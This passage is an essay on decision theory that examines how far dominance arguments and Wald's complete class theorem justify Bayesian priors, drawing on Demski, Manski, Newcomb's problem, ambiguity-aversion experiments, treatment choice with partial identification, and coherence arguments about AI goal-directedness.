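Demski would apply this theorem in each state separately. In state 1, the agent prefers C to B and B to A, so by continuity she finds some lottery between C and A exactly as good as B. If that lottery gives C a chance of 1/9, B's utility is a ninth of the way from A's to C's, as it is with payoffs of 1 for A, 2 for B and 10 for C. The same holds in state 2, with A and C reversed. The payoffs therefore already encode which lotteries the agent prefers to B in each state, which is why a mixture of A and C beats B in both states exactly when it gives each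 of them a chance of more than 1/9.

In the comments on the essay, jessicata objected that preferences over lotteries imply a belief in probabilities. Demski answered that the lotteries are a temporary step and that he removes the assumption later. The objection is reasonable until then, because each entry in a payoff profile is already an expected utility. Someone who doubts that expected utility is the right measure has no reason to accept the starting point.

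A defender can reply that the starting point is modest. Many people who refuse to put a probability on an election or a new technology are willing to do so for coins and dice. The theorem then extends the use of probabilities from cases where the odds are known to cases where they are not. This is a substantial result, but it does not derive expected utility from the avoidance of dominated choices alone.

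### What the coin's odds contribute

Without the coin, B is undominated although it is not optimal under any prior, so the argument fails in this example. The coin is better than B only on average, because it pays 1 half the time.

Wald measured a rule's performance in each state by its average. Manski points out that this is a choice, and mentions quantiles as an alternative that has attracted little attention. Suppose a cautious agent judges each option by the 25th percentile of its payoff. By this measure, the fair coin is worth 1 in each state and B is worth 2. Changing the odds does not help, because a mixture that does better than B in state 1 must select C more than three-quarters of the time, and its 25th percentile in state 2 is then 1. No mixture is better than B in one state without being worse in the other, so B is undominated by this agent's own measure.

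If the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, however, averaging is not a further choice, because the utility scale is constructed so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average. An agent who judges lotteries by their 25th percentile violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so she has no such scale. Whether she is making a mistake depends on whether she ought to accept the axioms, of which independence is the most disputed.

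### Putting the coins inside the states

Demski proposes to derive independence from admissibility. He treats a coin like the thermometer's error, splitting each state into one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. A randomised rule is then an ordinary plan that depends on how the coin lands. He claims that an agent who violates independence always has a Pareto improvement available, his term for a rule that dominates hers.

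The essay only sketches this step, which might go as follows. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, yet chooses "Y if heads, Z if tails" over "X if heads, Z if tails". The plan she rejected dominates the one she chose, because it gives her something she prefers if the coin lands heads and the same thing if it lands tails.

This reasoning assumes that her preference for X over Y after heads doesn't depend on what tails would have brought. Some people who violate independence would deny this, since they may feel that winning nothing is worse if they gave up a certain prize for the gamble. Such a person can say that "nothing, after turning down a sure prize" is a different result from "nothing", and that she never preferred X to Y regardless of what tails would have brought. The assumption that an agent can rank the results in each state without considering the other states therefore contains much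 of the independence axiom.

Demski also wants to drop the continuity axiom. He cites a theorem by Marcus Pivato about preferences that can be separated into components, which yields utilities without that axiom, although some may be infinite. Demski says the coins then represent randomised rules and no probabilities need to be assumed.

With the coin inside the states, however, it is harder to argue against B. "A if heads, C if tails" now pays 1 in state 1 with heads and 10 in state 1 with tails, and these payoffs are reversed in state 2. B pays 2 in all four cases, so it is no longer dominated. To reject it, the agent must prefer, within state 1, a plan that pays 1 on heads and 10 on tails to one that pays 2 on both. She might do so because she regards heads and tails as interchangeable and thinks that gaining 8 on one outweighs losing 1 on the other. But avoiding dominated plans does not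 require either of these attitudes to the coin.

In 2018, Demski wrote that a detailed version of the derivation was "being worked on". A 2025 copy of the essay still has that wording, and a reader's request for an explanation of the independence step has no reply. It is unclear whether he completed the proof. Until someone does, the argument must assume known odds.

### Manski's objection

The economist Charles Manski rejects the usual case for expected utility for much the same reason as Demski. In *Actualist rationality* (2008, published 2011), he argues that advice should help an agent do well in the choice she actually faces. Axioms such as transitivity and independence concern whether her choices are consistent across many possible menus. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good harvest from the crops available to her, and has no obvious reason to care whether her decision is consistent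 with what she would do if offered others.

Manski therefore accepts only two general requirements. An agent should not choose a dominated action, and if she uses known odds, she should not choose a *stochastically dominated* one. An action is stochastically dominated if, for every level of welfare, another action is at least as likely to exceed it, and for some level more likely. Any choice that meets both requirements is rational in his view. Maximising expected utility is one acceptable way to choose among the remaining actions. Minimax is another, and so is *minimax regret*, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best result possible in each state.

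Demski agrees with much of this, but says that Manski dismisses the complete class theorem as another bad argument. The 2008 paper does not discuss the theorem. Demski replies that the theorem meets Manski's own standard almost exactly, since it relies on dominance in the choice the agent faces and ignores all other menus.

Manski's requirements still permit an action that is not optimal for any prior. B is such an action, and it meets both requirements. Neither A nor C dominates it, and no mixture of the two stochastically dominates it in both states, because every such mixture sometimes pays 1 and B never does.

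The same disagreement affects one of Manski's own examples. A farmer with three fields plants corn in the first, soy in the second and nothing in the third, which earns her 1 in each state. Her choices are intransitive, since she takes corn over soy, soy over nothing, and nothing over corn. Manski regards them as sensible diversification, and both minimax and minimax regret allow them when she cannot randomise. But she could average 1.5 in each state by planting soy in the second field and corn in the third, and tossing a fair coin to choose between corn and soy in the first. Splitting the first field equally between the two crops would earn her 1.5 for certain, but Manski's farmer cannot split a field, so she would have to use the coin and risk ending up with 0.

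Whether the coin improves on her plan depends on what the numbers measure. If they are profits, as in Manski's example, she needs a reason to care about the average rather than, say, a low percentile. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the average is the right measure by construction, but obtaining them requires knowing her preferences among lotteries nobody has offered her. Manski objects to this kind of hypothetical choice. Demski's reply therefore succeeds for an agent who already values gambles with known probabilities by their average utility, but for anyone else it depends on the unfinished derivation.

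### When the state may depend on the choice

Dominance can be a bad guide when an agent's choice affects which state is true. Suppose getting a flu vaccination adds 1 to an agent's loss and catching flu adds 50. If the states are "flu" and "no flu", skipping the vaccination reduces her loss by 1 in both, so it dominates getting vaccinated. This argument is wrong because the vaccination makes flu less likely. The states should instead describe what would happen under each choice. In one such state, she catches flu only if she is unvaccinated. Her loss there is 1 with the vaccination and 50 without it, so skipping it is no longer dominant.

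People disagree about whether the states need to be changed in this way in some problems. The best known is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

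| Choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each state. If money measures utility, taking only the closed box is uniformly dominated, and no prior over the contents makes it optimal. Now suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Those who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000.

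People who favour taking both boxes reason that the money is already in place, and that a friend who could see into the closed box would advise taking both whatever it held. They accept that people who take only one box usually leave richer, but attribute this to the predictor, which rewarded them before they chose. On this view, known as causal decision theory, dominance reasoning is sound as long as the choice does not causally affect the state.

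Those who favour taking only the closed box reply that the agent's choice is strong evidence about what that box contains, so when she considers taking both boxes, she should expect the closed one to be empty. Evidential decision theory therefore weights each result by the probability of the state given the choice, and accepts dominance reasoning only when the choice gives no information about the state. Its supporters add that an agent who cares about results should be troubled by a principle whose followers reliably end up poorer.

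The dispute also affects how to list the states. They could instead be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Taking only the closed box then pays ($1,000,000, $0) and taking both pays ($1,000, $1,001,000), so neither dominates. Taking only the closed box is optimal if the probability of a right prediction is at least 50.05%. A causal decision theorist will object that, once the contents are fixed, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction is right, much as a vaccination affects whether she catches flu. An evidential decision theorist will object to the first table instead, because there the choice carries information about the state. The complete class theorem applies to either table, so it cannot determine which one the agent should use.

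Demski raises this difficulty in the comments on his essay. He mentions another writer's suggestion that dominance arguments fail once an agent properly accounts for what she controls, and says he is not sure whether it makes sense. He also asks whether the theorem applies when some of the uncertain statements refer to themselves. Many ordinary problems raise neither worry. The factory inspector's decision to accept or reject a lot does not change how many units are defective, and once she has seen the test result, she learns nothing more about them from her decision.

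## Whether the weights are beliefs

If the premises hold and an agent in a finite problem follows an undominated rule, the theorem guarantees that her rule is optimal for some full-support prior. A prior can therefore describe her choice, but it does not follow that she used one to choose, or that she should have.

Suppose the factory inspector follows the company manual, which says to accept a lot when the tested unit is sound, and has never considered how many lots are bad. Her rule is optimal for any probability of a good lot between 5/14 and 5/6, so she acts as if she held such a probability, although she has no opinion about it. Even if she had one, we could learn little about it from a range this wide.

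The commenter jessicata raised this objection in the discussion of *Complete Class*. Her example was Nash bargaining, which picks the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains. That outcome also maximises some weighted sum of the gains, but nobody used the weights to find it. She called the weighted sum a "rationalization" and said the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed and said he would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy leads to.

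A single agent could copy the procedure by maximising the product of her payoffs in the two states. Given A = (1, 10) and C = (10, 1), she would toss a fair coin, because her expected payoff would be 5.5 in each state, for a product of about 30, while either action alone gives a product of 10. Equal weights on the states support the coin toss, but she chose it by maximising the product. Nehring (2016) takes a similar view of representation theorems, which match a class of behaviour with a formula. Their official purpose is to redescribe the behaviour compactly, which is "not an explanation of such behaviour".

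### Acting against one's own beliefs

Now suppose an agent does have beliefs and is 99% sure of state 2, but takes C anyway. By her own probabilities, C has an expected payoff of 1.09 and A has 9.91. Yet nothing dominates C, which is optimal for any prior that gives state 1 a probability of at least 1/2. The prior that the theorem matches to her choice is therefore far from her own beliefs, which give state 1 a probability of only 1%.

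Most people would say that she is making a mistake, but a critic can't show this from dominance alone. He could add the premise that she should treat 99% confidence like a 99% chance in a lottery. A would then yield 10 with probability 0.99, and C would yield 10 with probability 0.01, so Manski's ban on stochastically dominated actions would rule out C. The premise is plausible, but it concerns how beliefs should guide choice, and she can deny it without choosing a dominated action.

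Some economists would answer that her choice reveals what she really believes, whatever she tells people. On this view, a belief is just the weight that fits a person's choices. One choice usually fits many sets of weights. A long record of choices might narrow them down, but even a complete record would not separate her probabilities from her utilities.

### How likely a state is and how much it matters

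Doubling every payoff in state 1 changes A to (2, 10), B to (4, 2) and C to (20, 1). Under weights of (1/3, 2/3), A and C tie at 22/3, just as they tied at 5.5 under equal weights and the original payoffs. B scores 8/3, the same fraction of the best score as before. The new weights and payoffs therefore support exactly the same choices as the old ones.

Only the product of weight and payoff affects the ranking of rules. A rule that is optimal for a full-support prior p is also optimal for any other full-support prior q if the payoffs in each state s are multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Dominance cannot distinguish between these two pairs of prior and payoffs, because it compares payoffs only within a state. An agent might put a large weight on state 1 because she thinks it likely, or because more is at stake for her there.

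Demski's argument constructs utilities separately for each state, and nothing in the construction relates the unit of utility in state 1 to the unit in state 2. In state 1, for example, it places B a ninth of the way from A to C, which fits payoffs of 1, 2 and 10 as well as payoffs of 2, 4 and 20. The argument can therefore show that some weights support an agent's choice, but the values of those weights depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

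Evidence does not distinguish the two either. With the earlier signal, which matches the state 80% of the time, seeing signal 1 changes equal weights to (0.8, 0.2) and weights of (1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 1/3). A and C then score 2.8 and 8.2 with the original payoffs, and 14/3 and 41/3, or 5/3 times as much, with the doubled payoffs. An observer who watched the agent respond to every possible signal still could not tell which prior she held.

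In the discussion of Demski's essay, the commenter cousin_it suggests doing without probabilities. His agents have only a utility function over "combined outcomes", each of which lists what happens in every possible world. Demski mentions that the weights could also be read as a "caring measure", and points out that the justification would still rest on avoiding dominated choices.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, the standard foundation for subjective expected utility, yield a single prior and so seem to avoid the problem, but they do this by treating some outcomes as worth the same in every state. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, shows that the prior depends on which outcomes are treated this way. In its example, the states are exchange rates between dollars and yen.

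In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen, and the agent's utility is proportional to the amount of money. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 100 and one that pays $1 if the rate is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, she must give each rate a probability of 1/2. But the first ticket's payoff is worth 100 yen and the second's is worth 200, so if a yen is worth the same to her in both states, she must give the rate of 100 a probability of 2/3. Both accounts fit all her choices, and in both, utility does not depend on the state.

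A common reply is to find a prize that the agent values equally in every state, then ask whether she would rather win it if a certain event occurs or if a red ball is drawn from an urn with known contents. The proportion of red balls at which she is indifferent is her probability for the event. This works well when the prize does have the same value in every state. But suppose the prize is money, and a homeowner thinks that a fire has a 1% chance and that money would be worth twice as much to her after one. If the prize is worth 1 to her without a fire, a ticket that pays after a fire is worth 0.02, and an urn ticket with chance q is worth 1.01q. She is indifferent when q is about 2%, so the method gives about twice her actual probability, and nobody could detect the error from her choices between tickets.

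Another reply is to ask people for more than their ordinary choices. Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that observations could not uniquely separate tastes from beliefs when utility depends on the state. Peter Fishburn had proposed axioms in 1973 that do yield a unique prior, but they require people to compare acts under different conditions, such as planting corn given a drought and planting soy given rain. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved another uniqueness theorem using imaginary lotteries that determine both the prize and the state. Such comparisons would show how much a payoff in one state is worth relative to a payoff in another. But no farmer can choose between a drought and rain, and Demski and Manski both wanted a justification that does not rely on hypothetical choices.

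The problem matters to someone who wants to read the weights as a forecast, but an agent who only wants to choose well can ignore it, because she needs only the products of the weights and the utilities.

### Worst-case choosers who look Bayesian

An agent can also look as if she has a prior when she deliberately avoids using one. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) is about decisions under Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. Kuzmics uses "Waldian" for someone who makes decisions as Wald did. A Waldian may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but she always chooses as if she maximised it, even if she is maximising her worst-case payoff.

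When the worst-case maximiser can choose A, C or any mixture of them, she picks the fair coin, which she strictly prefers to both A and C. No expected-utility maximiser has that preference, because a mixture's expected utility lies between those of its parts. But an expected-utility maximiser with equal weights is indifferent among all the mixtures and might well pick the coin too, so someone who saw only the choice could not tell the two agents apart.

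This holds in general because, if some rule did better than hers in every state, its worst case would also be better and she would have picked it. Her choice is therefore never uniformly dominated, so by Pearce's lemma it is optimal under some prior. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, explain that the same reasoning covers most economic models of ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. In these models, a decision maker never chooses an option when another single option on the menu is better in every state. Their choice can depart from expected utility only if a mixture of options beats it in every state but no single option does, which can't happen once the mixtures are also on the menu.

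The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961. In a recent variant, one urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent bets on white, green or yellow, and wins a prize if a ball drawn from the urn with that colour matches her bet. Many people bet on white. No prior makes white the best bet, because the probabilities of green and yellow add up to one, so the larger is at least 50%, while white's is 49%. Howard Raiffa pointed out in the same year that a person who tosses a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins half the time, whatever the second urn contains. White therefore resembles B, with green and yellow in place of A and C.

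The agent must also stick to the result of the toss. Suppose the worst-case maximiser tosses her coin between A and C and it selects A. She now faces a worst case of 1, whereas B would guarantee her 2 and another toss would restore 5.5. She will want to toss again after every toss, and if she stops tossing she will take B. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, describe this regress for the urns and state that Kuzmics's result applies to an agent who can randomise and commit herself to the outcome.

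They also tested what people choose after reflection. In one set of treatments, 202 subjects could let a third party toss a fair coin and have the experimenter place the matching bet for them, which made the commitment binding. In another, 162 subjects could bet only on one of the three colours. Some subjects first watched two videos. One showed that the toss wins half the time whichever ball is drawn, and the other showed that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. When the coin was available, 37% of subjects who saw no videos bet on white, compared with 23% of those who saw both. When the coin was not available, the figures were 45% and 58%.

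Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people find ambiguity aversion more appealing as a standard than expected utility. Their evidence is suggestive. The gap between 58% and 23% is much too large to be chance, although they had not planned to test it. The rise from 45% to 58% could easily be chance. The wording of the advice also mattered a lot. Among subjects without the coin who had seen only the video that favours tossing, just 27% bet on white. Still, many people seem willing to give up an option when they see a better one on the menu, without accepting that they must choose as if they had a prior.

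### Two menus and one set of weights

So far the agent has faced one menu at a time. Suppose she now faces two, and the same unknown state determines her payoffs from both. The first offers A = (1, 10) and C = (10, 1). The second offers E = (1, 20) and C again. She can randomise between the two options in each menu.

If she maximises the worst case in each menu separately, she takes A with probability 1/2 in the first menu, for a payoff of 5.5 in each state. In the second, taking E with probability t gives 10 − 9t in state 1 and 1 + 19t in state 2. She chooses t = 9/28, which makes both payoffs equal, at about 7.1.

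The two choices have different supporting weights. Equal weights support the first. In the second menu, moving from C to E loses 9 in state 1 and gains 19 in state 2, so the weights must be (19/28, 9/28). She acts as if state 1 had a 50% probability in one choice and about 68% in the other, though she has learned nothing in between. These numbers come from the menus, and they cannot both be her opinion of how likely state 1 is.

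If payoffs from the two menus add up, she is also wasting utility:

| Change of plan | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First menu: move probability 1/2 from A to C | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Second menu: move probability 1/2 from C to E | −4.5 | +9.5 |
| Total | 0 | +5 |

She gains 5 in state 2 and loses nothing in state 1. If she moves only 0.4 in the second menu, she gains 0.9 in state 1 and 3.1 in state 2, so her original pair of choices is uniformly dominated. In the first menu she was giving up one unit in state 1 for each unit in state 2, when the second menu offered more than two units in state 2 for each unit given up in state 1.

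When the payoffs of two choices add, the weighted payoff of the pair is the sum of the separate weighted payoffs, so a prior supports the pair only if it supports both choices. By the theorem for finite problems, the pair is therefore undominated exactly when a single full-support prior supports both choices.

The worst-case maximiser can keep her criterion if she applies it to the two menus together instead of to each separately. She then always takes C from the first menu and takes E from the second with probability 9/14. Her total is about 14.2 in each state, up from 12.6, and weights of (19/28, 9/28) support both choices.

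The argument requires additive payoffs. It would fail if winning a prize from the first menu made a prize from the second less valuable, for instance because the agent needs only one car. It also requires a reason to judge the two choices together. If the agent meets the second menu unexpectedly, after settling the first, she can no longer trade one choice off against the other, and each choice was undominated in the decision as she understood it at the time.

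A plan with several contingencies meets both conditions automatically, because the agent chooses the whole plan at once and the expected utilities of its branches add up. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) used this fact to test ambiguity aversion without a coin. Subjects knew they would see two draws from the green-and-yellow urn, with the first ball replaced before the second. They had to specify in advance how they would bet after each of the four possible sequences.

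Of 27 subjects, 13 chose to bet on green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white after one of each in either order. This plan is dominated. Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so a subject can use the order as a fair coin. If she bets on green after one order and yellow after the other, she wins half of these cases, compared with 49% if she bets on white. Any plan that bets on white after two or more of the sequences is dominated. Because subjects could not randomise, a plan that bets on white after only one is undominated, although no prior supports it. Nobody chose such a plan, and 18 of the 27 subjects (67%) chose dominated ones. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 83%, but neither a prior nor the usual models of ambiguity aversion can describe those 18 choices.

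Prices can also take the place of the coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider a trader who may buy or sell up to one unit of an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1. Suppose she thinks the probability of the higher value is between 1/4 and 3/4 and judges each trade by its worst expected result. If she sees the price first, she will refuse to trade at any price between −1/2 and 1/2. Economists have used such refusals to explain why many people own no shares.

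Now suppose she must place limit orders, which specify in advance what to do at each price. Let the price be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the asset's value. She does better to buy at every price below 0 and sell at every price above it than to stay out of the market between −1/2 and 1/2. The extra purchases and sales are equally likely, so the asset's value cancels out. The extra purchases are at −1/4 on average and the extra sales at 1/4, which adds 1/8 to her expected payoff in either state. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that ambiguity-averse traders with limit orders always behave like some expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk, even when prices carry information about value. For many of the models, the prior that fits such a trader's orders is one she already considered possible, or a mixture of such priors.

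The same hedging complicates experiments that ask each person for several choices. An ambiguity-averse person may vary her bets on purpose, because betting on green in one problem and yellow in another protects her against either composition of the urn. Researchers have found that few subjects choose consistently across problems, but this may not mean that the others lack settled preferences. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore gave each subject only one choice in their experiment with the videos.

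An agent who wants to avoid dominated combinations therefore has good reason to use the same weights for every choice that depends on the same state, and to revise them by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. Arguments about sure loss in betting support the same consistency. The weights implied by market prices can be consistent without matching any trader's opinion, and an agent's fixed weights need not be her beliefs either. She could choose the weights (19/28, 9/28) by rolling dice and apply them to both menus while remaining 99% sure of state 2. She would then take C from the first menu against her own judgement, but no other plan would dominate hers.

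## How much behaviour dominance excludes

An undominated plan can still be absurd. The researcher Katja Grace suggested the example of an agent who sits down at her desk and stabs the nearest pencil into her eye. Nothing dominates this plan if one possible state contains gods who give their highest reward only for eye-stabbing. Any other plan does worse in that state, including one that tosses a coin to decide whether to stab. In a finite problem, the plan is therefore optimal for some full-support prior. The same argument works for any act after any observation, if some possible state rewards it in the same way.

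### Adding states that reward odd choices

Suppose the problem with actions A, B and C gains a third state, in which only B pays.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A fair coin between A and C still beats B by 3.5 in the first two states, but it yields 0 in state 3. Any plan that doesn't always choose B yields less than B's 10 in that state, so nothing dominates B. B would still be undominated if its payoff in state 3 were only 0.001.

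The size of the reward matters only once the agent has a prior. If state 3 has probability r, the fair coin gains 3.5(1 − r) over B from the first two states and loses 10r in the third, so B can be optimal only if r is at least 7/27, or about 26%. With a reward of 0.001, this threshold would be over 99.9%, and with a reward of 1,000, about 0.35%.

Dominance would exclude no plans in this problem if state 3 were replaced with three states, each paying 1 for a different action and nothing for the other two. The agent's expected payoffs in these states would be her probabilities of taking A, B and C. To dominate her plan, another plan would have to give each action at least as high a probability as hers does. Since the probabilities add up to one, it would have to be the same plan.

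Every plan is therefore admissible, and every plan maximises expected payoff under the same full-support prior. This prior gives 1/18 to each original state, 3/18 to each of the states that reward A and C, and 10/18 to the state that rewards B, so each action has an expected payoff of 14/18. If the agent sees a signal before acting, the construction needs one extra state for each pair of signal and action, in which that signal is certain and only that action pays.

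### Choosing a policy from another country's trial

These extra states are contrived, but dominance also excludes nothing in a problem that economists take seriously. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) considers a policy maker who must decide what fraction of a population will receive a new policy. *Partial identification* means that she might not be able to learn whether the policy helps, even from unlimited data of the kind she has.

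In a simplified version of their main example, another country has tried the policy. The trial gives an estimate Y, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around the policy's true effect m in that country. The effect at home may differ from m by up to 5 in either direction, so if m is 3, it could be anything from −2 to 8.

If the two effects had to be equal, dominance would exclude everything except *threshold rules*, which adopt the policy when Y is above a fixed number and reject it otherwise. The number may be infinite, so "always adopt" and "never adopt" are also threshold rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues cite a 1956 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin, which shows that every other rule is dominated by some threshold rule. For example, a policy maker who adopts the policy only when Y is negative will adopt it 16% of the time if the true effect is 1 and 84% of the time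 if it is −1. Adopting it only when Y is positive reverses these percentages.

Once the effects can differ, even the perverse rule is admissible. Suppose another rule dominated it, and let m be 3. The other rule must adopt the policy at least as often as the perverse one, because the effect at home might be positive, and at most as often, because the effect might be negative. The two rules therefore have the same chance of adopting the policy, and the same reasoning applies to every m between −5 and 5. With normally distributed data, two rules with the same chance of adoption at every mean in an interval must make the same choice for almost every value of Y. The other rule therefore can't dominate the perverse one. The same argument works for any rule, so every rule is admissible.

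The theorem has three conditions. Welfare must be linear in the fraction of people who receive the policy, which rules out spillovers between them. The data must be normally distributed with known variances and covariances. The possible means must include an open set, such as the interval from −5 to 5, where the policy might either help or harm at each mean. Montiel Olea and colleagues also extend the result to other *boundedly complete* families of distributions, meaning those where a bounded function of the data averages zero under every distribution in the family only if it is zero almost everywhere.

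Even when the open set is small, the result implies that some foolish responses to overwhelming evidence are undominated. Suppose the policy maker adopts the policy when Y is between 0 and 20 but rejects it when Y is higher. If m is 25, the policy would bring a gain of at least 20 at home, yet she almost always rejects it. Adopting it above 20 as well could hurt her only if the effect at home were negative, which requires m to be below 5. Y would then exceed 20 with a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁰, but even that risk is enough to prevent the more sensible rule from dominating hers.

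Dominance can exclude a little more when the evidence conclusively rules out some states. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example in which the estimate and the effect at home are each within 1 of m. An estimate above 2 then proves that the policy helps, and one below −2 proves that it harms. Always tossing a coin is therefore dominated by a rule that adopts the policy when the estimate is above 2, rejects it when the estimate is below −2, and tosses a coin otherwise.

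With normal data, the policy maker needs another criterion, and the usual ones help little. If she maximises the worst case, she never adopts the policy, whatever the trial shows. Minimax regret uses the data, but infinitely many rules satisfy it in the simplified example. When Y is 5, one of these rules gives the policy to almost everyone and another to about 90% of the population.

### Utilities over whole histories

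So far the payoffs have been fixed and the list of states has grown. A similar problem arises when an observer sees only an agent's behaviour and may choose the payoffs to fit it. Some people argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility and will therefore be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the second claim does not follow from the first, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs his point with the example of a creature that merely twitches on the ground. It can count as an expected-utility maximiser if its utility is 1 when it makes exactly the movements it does make in each possible history, and 0 otherwise.

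Richard Ngo developed the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about which city she is in, but if she cares about whole histories, she may like round trips. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utilities to attach to snapshots of the world instead of histories.

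Requiring snapshots would also exclude sensible goals. Someone may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, and there may be no snapshot with enough information to show whether this happened. The requirement also wouldn't settle the traveller's case, because she never returns to quite the same snapshot. She is older and has new memories, and an observer can call her inconsistent only after deciding that such differences don't matter to her. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument.

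Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that coherence can still help us predict behaviour. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on those an observer could invent for it. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if its internal workings lead it to favour both gym access and saving money, the program and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour.

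This is a good answer to the claim that coherence has no bearing on behaviour, although it requires knowing how the agent works internally. Grace expects that agents who remove such conflicts will usually pursue more ordinary goals more effectively, and will rarely come to value a particular series of twitches. She presents this as a guess and says nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is; humans have remained inconsistent for a very long time.

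### A theorem about final results

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which John Wentworth posted in 2024, restricts utilities enough that some behaviour conflicts with them. An agent moves through a series of positions and values only the one she occupies at the final time, T. The essay calls these positions "states", but they are stages within one history, not different ways the world might be. Her current position and action fully determine her next position. A *policy* specifies her action for every position at every time.

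Some policies are optimal only if every final position has the same value, in which case all policies are optimal. A policy has an inconsistent preference between two final positions if, when both are within reach, it sometimes leads to one and sometimes to the other. By the theorem, the policies that are optimal only when all values are equal are exactly those for which a chain of such inconsistencies connects all the final positions.

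Suppose Ngo's traveller has two free moves, and with each she can go to any of the three cities or stay where she is. Under the circular policy, she always moves to the next city, so she ends in Berkeley if she starts in San Francisco, in San Francisco if she starts in San Jose, and in San Jose if she starts in Berkeley. Each city is where she ends up from one of the starting points, and she could have reached any city from any of them, so the policy is optimal only if she doesn't care where she ends up. If she does care, going straight to her favourite city and staying there is never worse and is better from at least one starting point.

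Now suppose she stays where she is when in San Francisco or San Jose, but goes from Berkeley to San Jose. Her choices are inconsistent only between San Francisco and San Jose. The policy is optimal if she values each of those cities at 1 and Berkeley at 0.

Each of her two moves can assign destinations to the three cities in 27 ways, so she has 729 policies. Only the last move matters for the theorem, because she can reach any city from any other. The theorem excludes a policy when its last move sends the three cities to three different destinations. This is true of 6 of the 27 assignments, so the theorem excludes 162 policies, or 22%. An observer who sees one journey can't exclude any policies, because the traveller may like the city where it ended. Even an observer who saw a journey from each of the three starting points could exclude only the 36 policies in which all three end in different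 cities. The full result depends on what she would do at positions she may never reach, and Manski objects to relying on this sort of hypothetical choice.

The essay explains that the restriction to final positions is essential, because any policy becomes optimal if the traveller also gets a large enough reward for each move it prescribes. The theorem is therefore about agents who act now for the sake of later results. It also leaves out uncertainty, so it yields values but no prior. The essay notes that the proof fails if the agent is unsure of her current position.

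A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to have utilities of this restricted kind. The theorem can't provide a reason, because it assumes the restriction.

### Where the restrictions come from

Whoever frames a decision problem decides which states to include. The factory inspector can dismiss the rule "accept a lot only if the tested unit is defective" because it is dominated over the two kinds of lot on her list. If she added a lot whose buyer pays extra only for the use of that rule, the rule would become admissible. She leaves such buyers out because of what she knows about her trade.

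We can also exclude odd choices by limiting the probability an agent may give to the states that reward them. In the problem with a third state, B is never optimal for an agent who gives that state a probability below 26%. But larger rewards require a lower limit, and if rewards are unbounded, no limit above zero is low enough. We therefore have to bound the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

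A modest judgement of this kind can let the policy maker discard every rule except the threshold rules. Suppose she thinks that, whatever the effect m in the other country, the effect at home is on average the same. Her expected gain from the policy is then m, so her problem is again Karlin and Rubin's. She needs no opinion about how large m is, but she does need one about how the two countries differ, and she can't use the trial to check that opinion.

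Restrictions on utilities can come from the agent, who knows whether she enjoys round trips, or from someone who has examined how she makes decisions. An observer who has only her past behaviour must assume these restrictions. If he assumes that the traveller cares only about her money and where she ends up, he will conclude that her round trip cost her $150 and gained her nothing. She can dispute that assumption by saying that she liked the view.

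## Bets that lose in every state and forecasts beaten in every state

Dominance excludes little when an observer can add states or choose the payoffs as they like. A bet leaves less room for this, because its terms fix what it pays in each state. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets in the 1930s to argue that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey had already remarked in passing that anyone who breaks those laws is open to bets that are bound to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that people still disagree about what he meant to show.

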